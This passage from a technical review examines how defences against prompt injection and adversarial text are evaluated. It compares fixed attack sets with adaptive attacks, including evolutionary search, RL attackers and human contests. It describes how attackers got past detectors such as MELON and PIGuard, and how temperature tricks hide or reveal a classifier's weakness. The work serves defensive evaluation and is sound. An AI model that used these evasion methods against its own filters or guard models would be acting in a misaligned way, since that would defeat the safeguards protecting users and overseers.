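The rare-word filter did well against TextFooler and PWWS but much worse against the two subtler attacks, whose replacement words are less unusual. Its AUC fell from 87.1 against TextFooler to 78.4 against TFAdjusted, a stricter version of the same attack. Yoo and colleagues tuned this filter's definition of a rare word on examples of each attack but used no attack texts to set up the other two filters, so the results, if anything, understate the density filter's lead.

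AUC can hide differences that matter in practice, since it averages over all thresholds, including ones that nobody would use. On the short film reviews in SST-2, the rare-word and density filters had almost the same AUC against PWWS attacks on BERT (86.7 and 86.6). But at a false positive rate of 10%, the rare-word filter caught 79.9% of the attacks and the density filter 54.3%. Every filter was weaker against TextFooler on these reviews (median length 16 words) than on the much longer IMDb reviews.

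Yoo and colleagues then gave the attacker some knowledge of the density filter. The modified TextFooler kept editing after the label changed, until the text's features looked more typical of the wrong class. On RoBERTa, the density filter's AUC fell from 98.6 to 92.9. The attack needed 786 queries per text instead of 625, and changed more words. These extra changes made the attack easier for the other filters to detect, and the perplexity filter's AUC rose from 78.4 to 84.4. A filter's score can therefore overstate its strength when the attack was designed to evade a different filter.

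The researchers brought the density filter's AUC back up to 94.5 by adjusting RoBERTa's features with 80 earlier attack texts. Because this adjustment uses attack examples, the adjusted filter no longer belongs in the "none" rows of the first table.

### When attacks are rare

A false positive rate of 10% may look reasonable in a test where half the texts are attacks. Real traffic is usually mostly harmless. If p is the share of inputs that are attacks, the share of flagged texts that are really attacks, called the precision, is

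p × TPR ÷ (p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR),

where TPR is the share of attacks caught and FPR is the false positive rate.

The density filter detects 96.6% of TextFooler attacks at a false positive rate of 10%. If one input in 1,000 is an attack, then out of 100,000 inputs the filter catches about 97 of the 100 attacks, but it also flags 9,990 of the 99,900 harmless inputs. Only about 1% of the 10,087 flagged texts are attacks. For half of the flagged texts to be attacks, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.1%, with no loss of detection. Confirming a rate that low requires thousands of harmless texts. Even a test on 3,000 of them with no false positives would only show, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below about 0.1%.

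Recent detectors for LLMs have the same problem. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) calculates the precision of a fine-tuned DeBERTa detector at three ratios of harmless prompts to injections. With the same threshold throughout, precision is 89.3% at 90 to 10, 43.1% at 99 to 1 and 7.0% at 999 to 1.

*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) looks at detectors that examine a record of an agent's actions. One had an AUC of 87.9%, but when 2% of the runs were attacks, it raised 12.2 false alarms for every correct one. A better detector, with an AUC of 93.6%, still had a precision of only 23.8%. Its developers had set the threshold to catch 80% of attacks, but it caught 68.2% in the test runs.

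A test set with too many attacks can make a detector look good, because some summary scores depend on the share of attacks. One such score is the area under the precision-recall curve. *From Detection to Decision* reports high values for this score and attributes them partly to its combined test data, 88.2% of which were attacks.

### Holding out attack methods and datasets

*Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (Akhi, 2026) shows how much the choice of test examples can matter for a guard model. Akhi generated 5,441 prompts in 16 categories and trained a DeBERTa classifier on them. The classifier scored 100% on a random tenth of the training pool held back for testing. But the prompts came from shared templates, and 70.1% of the held-back prompts began with the same 50 characters as a training prompt.

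Akhi then removed three types of attack from the training data: encoded instructions, instructions split into pieces, and attacks in other languages. Accuracy fell to 75.5%, compared with 66.0% for flagging every prompt. In a repeat of the experiment, the classifier caught every attack of the types it had trained on and 88.1% of the split instructions, but only 18.2% of the encoded ones.

Adding 24 examples of encoded and split attacks to the training data raised the classifier's accuracy from 66.7% to 96.5% on a test set of the remaining attacks of these types and harmless prompts. Akhi also wrote 200 new prompts, half of them harmless, using encodings and layouts absent from the dataset. On these prompts, the added examples raised detection of encoded attacks from 23.3% to 96.0%, but the share of harmless encoded prompts that the classifier let through fell from 92.0% to 9.3%. The classifier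 had learned to treat encoding itself as an attack because its training data contained no harmless encoded prompts. Testing it on new attacks without harmless prompts in the same encodings and layouts would not have revealed this.

An attack type also has to be new to the particular filter under test. A ProtectAI detector scored 93.6% on Akhi's held-out test without extra training, and caught all 300 encoded attacks. Akhi suggests that the detector's training data covered more attack types. On 60 human-written injections from a public deepset dataset, the same detector caught only 36.7%, while deepset's own detector, which was trained on another part of that dataset, caught 98.3%. Before comparing published filters, a tester therefore needs to find out what training data each developer used.

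Leaving out whole datasets is a stricter test than leaving out attack types. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) collected 18 public datasets with about 105,000 prompts and trained probes on the activations of Llama 3.1 8B. When training and test prompts came from the same datasets, the AUC was 99.6%. When Fomin left each dataset out of training in turn and tested on it, the combined AUC was 91.2%. For three other LLMs, the gap between the two AUCs was 8.0 to 16.5 points.

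One reason is that many of the datasets contain only attacks or only harmless prompts, so a probe can score well by recognising which dataset a prompt came from. Fomin trained another classifier to name the source dataset, and it was right up to 96.6% of the time. The probe wrongly flagged 0.8% of harmless emails from Enron, a former energy company, when other Enron emails were in its training data, and 17.4% when none were. A company that installed such a filter on its own email, which no public dataset contains, should expect a false-positive rate closer to 17.4%.

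An average detection rate can also hide large differences between types of attack. In the same study, LlamaGuard caught 97.4% of plainly harmful requests but only 27.4% of injections hidden in outside data, and it wrongly flagged 3.0% of harmless prompts. Prompt Guard 2 caught 37.3% of the injections and wrongly flagged 0.4% of harmless prompts.

If the filter is a general-purpose LLM instructed to look for attacks, the wording of the instructions acts like a threshold, trading missed attacks against false positives. Fomin tested four versions of the instructions with the same model. Detection of hidden injections ranged from 11%, with a false positive rate of 1.4%, to 93%, with a false positive rate of 18.9%. The version that detected 93% also flagged 91.1% of the harmless emails in one dataset. Published results for such filters should therefore include the exact instructions.

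Some filters do generalise well. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) describes AdvGuard, which detects only attempts to make a model reveal its hidden instructions. The researchers held out each of four attack families in turn, and AdvGuard caught an average of 99.98% of the unseen attacks with no false alarms. The narrow task probably helps, because all the attacks have the same goal. However, the harmless prompts used for training and testing came from the same pool, so the experiment doesn't show how AdvGuard handles unfamiliar harmless text.

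Comparing accuracy on two test sets is a poor way to measure generalisation if the sets contain different shares of attacks. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, reports that Qwen3Guard's accuracy fell from 91.0% on public prompts to 33.8% on 145 newly written ones. All but ten of the new prompts were attacks, while the public set included hundreds of harmless conversations. A guard model that rarely flags anything would score much worse on the new set even if the new attacks were no harder. The low score means that Qwen3Guard missed most of the new attacks, but the drop in accuracy doesn't measure how much its detection rate fell.

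### Harmless text that looks like an attack

A filter trained mostly on obvious attacks may flag harmless prompts because they contain words such as "ignore". *InjecGuard* (2024) calls these false alarms over-defence and introduces NotInject, a test set of harmless prompts containing words that are common in injections. The paper's guard model, later renamed PIGuard, was trained on harmless prompts of this kind to reduce over-defence.

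Removing the suspicious word from a prompt and testing again shows whether the word caused the false alarm. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) tested two guard models this way. ProtectAI's detector rejected 53.9% of the harmless prompts with the trigger word and 23.8% without it. LakeraGuard rejected 58.5% with the word and 47.7% without it, so most of its false alarms had some other cause.

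Other guard models do much better on such prompts. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) tested several on NotInject and found that Qwen3Guard flagged none of the prompts with one trigger word and 3.5% of those with three. IBM's Granite Guardian flagged 1.8% and 10.6%, respectively. Google's ShieldGemma flagged none, but NotInject contains no attacks, so a filter that never flags anything would get the same score.

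Tests of detectors for agents should include look-alikes, harmless inputs that resemble attacks, in the form of complete runs as well as short prompts. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, the detector with an AUC of 87.9% flagged 11.8% of ordinary harmless runs and 38.7% of harmless runs chosen to resemble attacks. Its precision in use would depend on how often look-alike runs occur and how often attackers try.

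### Measuring the whole system

A filter with a low false positive rate per document can still interrupt a large share of an agent's tasks, because the agent may read many documents during one task and the filter checks each of them. If the filter wrongly flags 1% of harmless documents and the agent reads 20 of them, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%, assuming the errors are independent.

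Correct alarms can also disrupt the user's task. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay an invoice, and an attacker has hidden an instruction in the invoice. If the filter blocks the whole document, the injection fails and the attack success rate (ASR) goes down. But the agent can't see the amount or the account number, so the bill goes unpaid. An attacker who only wanted to stop the payment would have succeeded, but the ASR wouldn't include that success.

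He and colleagues measured this effect with Prompt Guard and an agent based on Qwen3-4B. Under fixed attacks in AgentDojo, the filter reduced the average ASR from 33.3% to 10.3%. The share of attacked runs in which the agent completed the user's task also fell, from 44.5% to 25.5%. Without attacks, the agent completed about as many tasks with the filter (63.9%) as without it (61.9%). The loss under attack probably came from blocking documents that the user's task required, since false alarms on harmless documents would also have lowered task completion without attacks.

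A filter can avoid some of this damage by removing only the suspicious sentences. Liu, Ma and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text*, developed such a filter, called CAD (context-aware detection). It takes the user's request into account, because an instruction to send money may be part of one task and an attack on another. Write q for the request, s for the retrieved document, sⱼ for one of its sentences and s₋ⱼ for the document without that sentence. If φ turns text into a list of numbers, CAD describes the sentence with two lists:

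φ(sⱼ) and φ(q, s) − φ(q, s₋ⱼ).

The first represents the sentence alone, and the second represents how much it changes the meaning of the request and document together. A small neural network uses both to estimate the probability that the sentence is malicious, and CAD deletes the sentence if the estimate is above 0.5.

Liu and colleagues compared CAD with ten other defences, using an agent based on GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024. The fixed attack was a template supplied with AgentDojo and AgentDyn. For the adaptive attack, Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrote each injection over six rounds, based on whether the previous versions had worked against the defended agent. The table gives percentages for five of the filters, with AgentDojo before the slash and AgentDyn after it.

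| Filter | User tasks completed, no attack | User tasks completed, fixed attack | ASR, fixed attack | ASR, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.8 / 46.7 | 43.3 / 35.7 | 59.6 / 50.0 | 52.5 / 35.1 |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 62.6 / 36.7 | 38.3 / 33.5 | 56.1 / 48.4 | 49.7 / 35.6 |
| DataFilter | 64.2 / 40.0 | 53.6 / 33.1 | 12.8 / 22.4 | 33.8 / 31.8 |
| PIGuard | 44.5 / 20.0 | 31.7 / 20.3 | 0.0 / 4.2 | 26.7 / 17.8 |
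| ProtectAI | 47.4 / 0.0 | 31.2 / 1.5 | 7.9 / 7.1 | 16.0 / 13.2 |
| CAD | 57.6 / 36.7 | 50.6 / 27.3 | 0.0 / 3.5 | 8.0 / 8.6 |

Few attacks succeeded against ProtectAI's detector on AgentDyn, but the agent it protected completed none of the user's tasks, even without an attack. PIGuard also cut the number of completed tasks on AgentDyn by more than half, despite being trained on harmless text that resembles attacks. On AgentDojo, PIGuard stopped every fixed attack, but 26.7% of adaptive attacks succeeded. Nasr and colleagues also broke four commercial and open detectors with adaptive attacks. DataFilter, an LLM that removes injected instructions from documents, interfered least with ordinary tasks on both benchmarks but lost most of its protection under adaptive attacks.

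CAD had the lowest ASR of these filters under both kinds of attack. Its AgentDojo result needs some caution because Liu and colleagues generated the training data from examples in the same three AgentDojo environments they used for testing. AgentDyn is the fairer test because its tools and tasks were unfamiliar. CAD kept the ASR below 9% there, but under the fixed attack the agent completed 27.3% of the user's tasks, compared with 35.7% with no filter.

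The AgentDyn figure for ordinary tasks is also less certain than it looks. When Liu and colleagues raised CAD's threshold from 0.5 to 0.75, the share of tasks completed when there was no attack fell from 36.7% to 23.3%, even though a higher threshold makes CAD delete fewer sentences and so should do less harm to ordinary tasks. The drop is most likely due to chance variation between runs, since the scores are consistent with there being only about 20 tasks in each of AgentDyn's three environments.

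Two further experiments show why the ASR can't be the only measure. Liu and colleagues removed the surrounding document from CAD's calculation, so it judged each sentence only against the user's request. On AgentDyn, the adaptive ASR fell from 8.6% to 4.9%, but the share of tasks completed when there was no attack also fell, from 36.7% to 16.7%, because the simpler filter deleted more of everything. They also trained CAD on paraphrased injections and controlled how much weight these had in training. With a weight of 5%, no adaptive attack on AgentDojo succeeded and the agent completed 41.7% of ordinary tasks, but on AgentDyn it completed 3.3%.

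The adaptive attack in this study was sometimes weaker than the fixed template. Against the undefended agent on AgentDojo, it succeeded 52.5% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the template. Against Segment, another filter that removes injected text, it succeeded 22.9% of the time, compared with 53.8% for the template. A real attacker could use whichever worked better, so the higher of the two rates is the safer estimate for each filter.

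## Why a fixed attack set overstates a defence's strength

In Liu and colleagues' test on AgentDojo, PIGuard stopped every fixed attack but let through 26.7% of the adaptive ones. Gaps like this are common and have several causes, most of which would remain even if every stored attack text were valid and the judge made no mistakes.

### Stored attacks target an older model

An attack on a classifier usually stops at the first edit that changes the predicted label, so many stored texts only just fool the victim model. Suppose the victim model gives an edited negative review a 51% probability of being positive, and a retrained version gives it 49%. The stored text no longer works, but an attacker who can query the new version may only need to change one more word. The victim model has 0% accuracy on a set of attacks that succeeded against it, so such shifts can only raise the score.

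Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, found a similar effect in ordinary test sets. They used each of 18 models in turn to filter out the test items that were easy for that model. The remaining items were generally harder for all the models, but especially for models built on the same base as the filtering model. The models' ranking also changed with the choice of filtering model. The study used ordinary language-understanding questions and models from 2021 or earlier, but attack texts collected from one victim model are selected in much the same way.

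A fixed attack may fail against an LLM even when there is no defence. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that generates new injections, reports that a fixed attack succeeded in only 0.3% of cases against an undefended agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. The same attack would almost always fail after any defence was added to that agent, even one that did nothing.

### Developers train and tune on public examples

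Suppose a developer writes 20 versions of a filter and tests each on the same 100 attack prompts. Every version has a true detection rate of 70%, but the scores vary by chance. If the versions make independent errors, the best one will score about 78% on average. A developer who keeps that version and reports its score overstates its detection rate by about eight points, even without training on any of the prompts.

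Training a defence on the attack prompts can inflate its measured strength even more. Nasr and colleagues observe that many developers build particular attack examples into a defence and rely on the model to generalise from them. Fomin's probes did much worse on datasets left out of training. Fomin found that between 28% and 44% of the internal features that mattered most to the probes were shortcuts that depended on the dataset.

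Young suggests that guard models' training data may have included public test prompts, because all ten models in the study, not only Qwen3Guard, did worse on newly written prompts than on public ones. The smallest gap was 6.5 percentage points, for one version of Granite Guardian. This evidence is only indirect. About half of the new prompts presented harmful requests as research or business tasks, and these may be harder to detect than the older jailbreaks in the public sets.

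### Many entries repeat the same technique

A set of 1,000 jailbreak prompts might contain 900 versions of one role-play trick and 100 prompts that cover ten other techniques. A filter that recognises only the role-play trick catches 90% of the set, but an attacker can get past it with any of the other ten. The usual margin of error for 1,000 prompts, about two points either way, is also misleading, because it holds only if the prompts are independent, and this filter treats 900 of them alike.

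Some widely used attack sets overstate a defence's strength. *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models* (2026) criticises several public sets for relying on old, repetitive templates, such as role-play and commands to ignore earlier instructions, which many filters have already learned to recognise. It also warns that a filter can learn the style of prompts collected from hacking games and still miss realistic attempts to steal data.

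Testing on several collections helps reveal when a fixed attack set overstates a defence's strength. *PIArena* (2026), a platform for running the same defences on different benchmarks, reports that defences often work on one benchmark but fail on others. Adding more prompts of the same kind would not have exposed those failures, just as training on PISmith's larger collection of injections did not produce a safer agent in the *PIPETTE* experiments.

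### Developers patch published attacks one at a time

Suppose ten jailbreak templates are public and all of them work on a chatbot. The developer adds a rule against each one, and the attack success rate (ASR) on the stored set falls from 100% to 0%. An eleventh template that exploits the same weakness may still work, but the new ASR doesn't reflect this because it covers only the ten templates the developer already knew about.

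Carlini (2024), in *yet another broken defense*, describes a similar cycle with a defence for image classifiers. Changing one line of code broke the defence and reduced the model's accuracy to 0%. The developers added a component to prevent that attack, and Carlini broke the new version by changing another line. The developers then started work on another fix. A test that replayed only the first attack would have made the second version look secure.

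### Attackers choose their inputs after seeing the defence

A fixed attack set overstates a defence's strength because attackers, unlike people using a spelling checker, choose their words to defeat it. Suppose there are 50 ways to phrase an injection and a defence stops 49 of them. On a fixed set with equal numbers of each, the attack success rate is 2%, but an attacker who can keep trying will always succeed within 50 attempts.

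In symbols, let s(x) be 1 if attack text x succeeds against the defence and 0 if it fails. A fixed set D measures

average of s(x) over all x in D,

while a persistent attacker is interested in

maximum of s(x) over all x in B,

where B contains every text that the attacker could find and try within the query budget. Adding more texts from the same sources to D makes the average more precise, but doesn't bring it any closer to the maximum.

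Attacks also change when nobody is adapting them to a particular defence. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) collected 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts from February to December 2023. A detector trained on the first month's data missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. Retraining it every week on its own labels reduced the share it missed from 4% to 0.3%, with a false positive rate of 0.1%. Piet and colleagues assumed the attackers were unaware of the detector or did not try to evade it, so its performance fell much less than researchers have found when attackers respond to the defence.

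### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

The main evidence for those losses comes from Nasr and colleagues, who released their study in October 2025 and published it at the USENIX Security conference in 2026. They attacked twelve defences, most of which had originally reported success rates near zero. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve. They used four kinds of search:

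- **Gradient search** here means GCG. The researchers used it only against RPO, which optimises a protective prompt.
- **Reinforcement learning** trains an attacker LLM by rewarding it for attempts that come closer to success. The attacker read the methods section of the defence's paper, then made five attempts per session, with feedback after each one. It had 32 sessions for each test case.
- **Evolutionary search** has an LLM revise the most promising earlier attempts, while another LLM rates the results from 1 to 10. This search could make up to 800 queries per case.
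- **Human attackers** took part in a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. They could watch the agent's reasoning and actions and then revise their text, but nobody told them whether a defence was in place.

Eight of the defences protect agents against prompt injection. The researchers tested these with evolutionary search on 80 cases from AgentDojo's office, Slack and travel environments. The table shows the ASR in per cent for seven of these defences on three models. The figure before each arrow is for AgentDojo's fixed template, and the figure after it is for evolutionary search.

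| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 → 100 | 35 → 100 | 0 → 75 |
| Spotlighting (marks untrusted text) | 28 → 99 | 28 → 99 | 0 → 47 |
| Prompt sandwiching (repeats the user's request) | 21 → 95 | 25 → 100 | 0 → 69 |
| ProtectAI detector | 15 → 90 | 31 → 94 | 0 → 81 |
| Prompt Guard | 26 → 94 | 35 → 99 | 0 → 75 |
| Model Armor (Google's detector) | 28 → 90 | 33 → 82 | 0 → 56 |
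| PIGuard | 0 → 71 | 1 → 61 | 0 → 49 |
| MELON (runs the agent twice) | 0 → 89 | 23 → 95 | 0 → 71 |

The eighth defence is Meta-SecAlign, a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained to ignore simulated injections. Its developers had reported an ASR of 2% on AgentDojo's fixed attacks, but evolutionary search succeeded in 96% of cases. Adding Spotlighting to this model lowered the ASR for the fixed template to 1%, but the search still succeeded in 99% of cases. On Gemini and Llama, both prompt-based defences also left the agent almost as vulnerable to the search as it was without one.

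The detectors did little better, with the partial exception of PIGuard. On Gemini, the search succeeded in 71% of cases against PIGuard and 90% to 94% against the other three. But with PIGuard, the agent completed only 39% of ordinary tasks, compared with 74% with no defence. Prompt Guard and Model Armor had barely reduced the success of the fixed template, so a fixed test was enough to show their weakness. But PIGuard and MELON had perfect scores on that test with the same model.

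MELON is designed to detect actions that don't depend on the user's request. It runs the agent normally, then again with the request replaced by a harmless summarising task, and raises an alarm if both runs lead to the same action. The evolutionary search succeeded in 76% of cases on Llama without information about MELON. When the researchers supplied a description of the defence, the search found injections that took effect only in the normal run, and the rate rose to 95%.

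The other four defences faced different tests:

- Circuit Breakers trains a model to resist jailbreaks. Reinforcement learning achieved an ASR of 100% against it on HarmBench.
- StruQ trains a model to separate instructions from data. The same kind of attack succeeded in every case that the researchers tried.
- Data Sentinel checks whether a suspicious document stops a model from repeating a secret key. The attack avoided detection and redirected the model to another task about as well as if there had been no defence.
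- RPO faced both gradient search and reinforcement learning on HarmBench.

The fixed template never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence, so it could not show whether any of the defences helped. Under evolutionary search, the ASR was 75% with no defence, 47% with Spotlighting and 49% with PIGuard. With 80 cases, each figure has a margin of error of about ten points, but the drops from 75% are probably large enough to be real. The adaptive test therefore found partial protection that the fixed test had missed. Nasr and colleagues expect that a larger budget would also produce a high ASR against GPT-5 Mini.

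### People compared with automated search

The contest and the evolutionary search overlapped on 29 combinations of task, model and defence. The search succeeded on 69% of them, while for every combination at least one person succeeded. This comparison favours the people, because up to several hundred attempted each combination and the search ran only once. Only three people attempted all 29. One succeeded on 75%, slightly more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search.

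A defence can stop nearly all attacks and still fail when many are tried. In one contest challenge, 11.1% of submissions succeeded against an undefended agent based on Gemini 2.5 Pro with reasoning turned on. With the MELON defence in place, only 0.4% succeeded, or about one in 250. An attacker who could make hundreds of attempts would still have a good chance of success.

These shares are only rough measures of a defence's effect, because they also depend on who took part and how often they resubmitted similar texts. In another challenge, adding Prompt Guard to an agent based on Gemini 2.5 Flash appeared to raise the share of successful submissions from 9.3% to 23.8%. A filter that only blocks text is unlikely to help attackers that much.

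### Limits of the evidence

Nasr and colleagues chose their attacks to suit each defence, and the twelve defences did not all face the same benchmark or models, so their scores can't be used to rank them. For example, an attack success rate of 100% on HarmBench's harmful requests isn't directly comparable with 71% on AgentDojo's injections, because the tasks differ as well as the defences.

The attackers also had advantages that many real attackers lack. The evolutionary search could query the defended agent up to 800 times per case and used Gemini 2.5 Pro, with its maximum reasoning budget, to write new attempts. When it attacked a detector, it received the detector's decision and confidence score, whereas someone who hides an injection in an email may never learn whether it worked. However, the search rarely needed all 800 queries. Among successful attacks on Gemini, the median number of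 queries before the first success was 14 with Spotlighting, 20 with MELON and 46 with PIGuard. An attacker could also practise on a private copy of any publicly available defence.

The study leaves out an important group of defences, system-level designs that fix an agent's plan before it reads untrusted data. Most of the 80 AgentDojo cases require the injection to change the plan, so those attacks would fail by design. Nasr and colleagues point out that such defences suit only some tasks and noticeably reduce what an agent can do. They suggest testing these defences on tasks where the agent must choose its actions based on the data it reads.

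The researchers say that detectors are fairly easy to install and can still block some unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks, which makes them "a useful—but limited—component" of a broader defence. They object to treating a low attack success rate on known attacks as proof of security, and they warn against treating their own automated attacks as a new standard to pass. In their view, a test can show that a defence is broken, but failing to break it doesn't prove that it is secure.

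### Replies and later tests

Two of Meta-SecAlign's developers, Sizhe Chen and David Wagner, gave the most direct reply. They accepted the result and built a successor with three colleagues, one of whom had helped break Meta-SecAlign. In *SecPO*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) identify two faults in the original training. It used weak, fixed injections, and its training formula kept the model close to the undefended original even when the text contained an injection. The new formula compares the model's response with the original's response to the same text without the injection. The researchers also trained the new model on stronger injections, each the best of 240 attempts.

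They tested both methods on Qwen3.6-27B, an open model from 2026, and reproduced the evolutionary search on the same 80 AgentDojo cases. They also used SEP, a set of ordinary instructions paired with injected ones, and added TAP and PISmith, two attacks from the *PIPETTE* experiments. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) in per cent.

| Test | No defence | Meta-SecAlign | SecPO |
|---|---|---|---|
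| AgentDojo, fixed template | 26.9 | 2.2 | 0.0 |
| AgentDojo, evolutionary search | 81.3 | 78.8 | 8.8 |
| SEP, six fixed templates | 98.9 | 2.9 | 1.8 |
| SEP, evolutionary search | 100.0 | 93.7 | 13.3 |
| SEP, TAP | 100.0 | 90.1 | 12.5 |
| SEP, PISmith | 98.1 | 94.0 | 1.8 |

The two defended models were only 2.2 points apart on AgentDojo's fixed template but 70 points apart under evolutionary search, where Meta-SecAlign was hardly better than no defence. A developer who tested with only the fixed template would have had little reason to prefer the new method.

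Both changes to the training helped. On SEP, training with the stronger injections reduced the evolutionary search's attack success rate from 93.7% to 60.9%, and the new formula reduced it further to 13.3%. The researchers reused injections from an earlier search against Llama 3.1 8B instead of running a new search for Qwen. The stored injections were therefore useful as training data, even though they would have been a poor test of the finished defence.

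SecPO also raised the average cost of a successful attack on AgentDojo from $5.92 to $34.90, though the higher figure is based on only seven successes. In the successful attacks on SecPO that the researchers examined, the injection often presented the attacker's task as a necessary step in the user's own work. The attacks responded to the model's behaviour, but the researchers don't describe designing any around SecPO's training method, and the main tests gave attackers no access to the model's parameters. Chen and colleagues say that stronger attacks may still defeat the model.

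Testing with only one adaptive attack can also be misleading. *SecOPD* (Peng, Lian and colleagues, 2026) tested Meta-SecAlign on SEP with three attacks. A combination of fixed templates succeeded in 28.9% of cases, a basic adaptive attack in 5.5% and PISmith in 94.0%. The paper's own defence, also called SecOPD, reduced PISmith's success rate to 9.0%. But when Chen and colleagues later ran the evolutionary search against SecOPD, it succeeded in 86.7% of cases.

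Other researchers have confirmed the gap between fixed and adaptive tests, although its size depends on how they measure it. In a June 2026 study, He and colleagues found that fixed attacks had a low success rate against PIGuard, MELON and Meta-SecAlign, but adaptive attacks succeeded as much as 50.0% of the time. They ran the fixed attacks on 420 cases and the adaptive ones on 40 cases chosen because the undefended model was vulnerable, so part of the increase may come from the choice of cases.

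*AutoDojo* also reports that its generated injections restored a substantial ASR against most defences that had stopped the fixed attack. But against some weak defences, they succeeded less often than the fixed attack, as in Liu and colleagues' test. One reason is that the benchmark requires every new injection to differ from the stored ones, so it can't reuse one that already works.

Some defences have held up in later tests, at least for narrow tasks. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an automated attacker that tried to extract secrets over hundreds of rounds. Across more than 20,000 attacks on nine defence configurations, every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. An output filter, which used ordinary program code to check each response before the user saw it, allowed no leaks in 15,000 attacks. The filter's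 task was easier than most because the developer knew in advance which secrets it had to protect. The result doesn't show that a similar filter could recognise an unauthorised payment or a misleading summary.

Some developers still report results only for fixed attacks but limit their claims accordingly. *RAISED* (2026), a paper on another method of training agents to resist injections, leaves open the separate question of robustness to adaptive attacks. The researchers did try PISmith, but for most combinations of model and defence the attacker never earned any reward, so it had nothing to learn from. They left these runs out of their results rather than report an ASR of zero, because failing to train an attacker is not evidence that a defence works.

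## Checking whether the attack itself has failed

Re-running an attack avoids the problem of outdated attack texts because it searches for new ones that fool the defended model. If it finds few, the model may be robust, or the search may have failed even though adversarial examples exist. The score looks the same either way, so the tester has to check the attack as well as the defence.

### Gradient masking in image classifiers

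Researchers first studied this problem in image classifiers. The standard attack computes the gradient, changes each pixel slightly in the direction that raises the classifier's error, and repeats. A defence can stop this attack through gradient masking, which makes the gradient useless even if adversarial examples still exist.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a major machine-learning conference. Seven relied on masked gradients, and the researchers found a way around each kind of masking:

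- Some defences first cleaned the image with a step that had no usable gradient. The researchers ran the step as usual, but computed the gradient as if it left the image unchanged, which was nearly true.
- Others altered the image or the network at random, so the gradient from a single run was misleading. The researchers averaged the gradients from many runs.
- Others passed the image through so many repeated steps that the gradient shrank to almost nothing or became enormous. The researchers searched only among images that those steps would leave unchanged.

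These attacks cut accuracy to between 0% and 9% for six defences and to 55% for the seventh. One of the two remaining defences, a form of adversarial training, kept an accuracy of 47%, and the researchers found no sign of masking in it.

### A text classifier that only looks robust

TextFooler and PWWS don't use gradients, but they need a similar signal. They try an edit and see how far the classifier's confidence falls. Raina and colleagues showed that hiding this signal can make a text classifier look robust.

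A classifier first computes a raw score l for each class. The softmax formula then turns the scores into probabilities:

P(c | x; T) = exp(l_c ÷ T) ÷ Σₖ exp(l_k ÷ T).

T is called the temperature and is normally 1. Dividing all the scores by the same positive number doesn't change which is highest, so the classifier predicts the same label at any temperature. A very low temperature pushes the probability of that label towards 100%, and a very high one makes all the labels almost equally likely.

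Suppose a classifier scores "negative" 4 points higher than "positive" on a bad review. Deleting the word "film" reduces the gap to 3.5, and deleting "dull" reduces it to 2.

| Text | Gap between scores | Confidence at T = 1 | Confidence at T = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original review | 4.0 | 98.2% | 100% |
| Without "film" | 3.5 | 97.1% | 100% |
| Without "dull" | 2.0 | 88.1% | 100% |

At the normal temperature, TextFooler ranks "dull" as the most important word and tries to replace it first. At the low temperature, the three probabilities differ only after more than 80 decimal places, so the computer rounds them all to exactly 1. The attack can still detect when an edit changes the label, but not which edits bring the label closer to changing.

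Raina and colleagues applied a very low temperature to a DeBERTa classifier of Rotten Tomatoes film reviews. The classifier's average confidence rose from 97.1% to 99.98%, while its clean accuracy stayed at 89.0%. They then compared TextFooler's ranking of the words in each review before and after the change. The average correlation between the two rankings was only 0.29, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

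An attacker can undo the effect by choosing a better temperature for the search. Raina and colleagues used a set of clean texts xᵢ with correct labels yᵢ and looked for

T* = argmin over T of Σᵢ −log P(yᵢ | xᵢ; T).

The sum grows quickly when the classifier is confident and wrong, so the best T brings its confidence closer to its accuracy. The researchers ran the attack on a copy of the classifier with this temperature, then tested the texts on the overconfident version. Texts that fooled the copy also fooled the overconfident version, because the two always predict the same label. The table shows accuracy under attack in per cent.

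| Attack | Original classifier | Overconfident version | Overconfident version, recalibrated for the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 17.8 | 54.4 | 17.8 |
| PWWS | 20.4 | 59.3 | 20.5 |
| DeepWordBug | 20.1 | 65.6 | 21.6 |
| BAE | 31.4 | 37.7 | 31.4 |

A developer who ran only the ordinary attacks could report that accuracy under TextFooler had tripled, even though the classifier's predictions had not changed. On AG News, the same trick raised accuracy under TextFooler from 31.6% to 84.8%.

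A very high temperature can also hide the signal. It raised accuracy under TextFooler to 59.2% on AG News, but only to 21.0% on Rotten Tomatoes. Recalibration didn't correct the Rotten Tomatoes figure, so Raina and colleagues searched for the temperature at which an attack worked best. The search brought accuracy back down to 17.8%, but it is slower than recalibration because it requires running an attack many times. They recommend using at least the simpler recalibration in every robustness test.

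The tester needs the raw scores for this, because they can't be recovered from probabilities already rounded to 100%. Other designs can also hide the signal, so Li and colleagues did not allow vote counting in defences such as SAFER.

### Overconfidence as an accident of training

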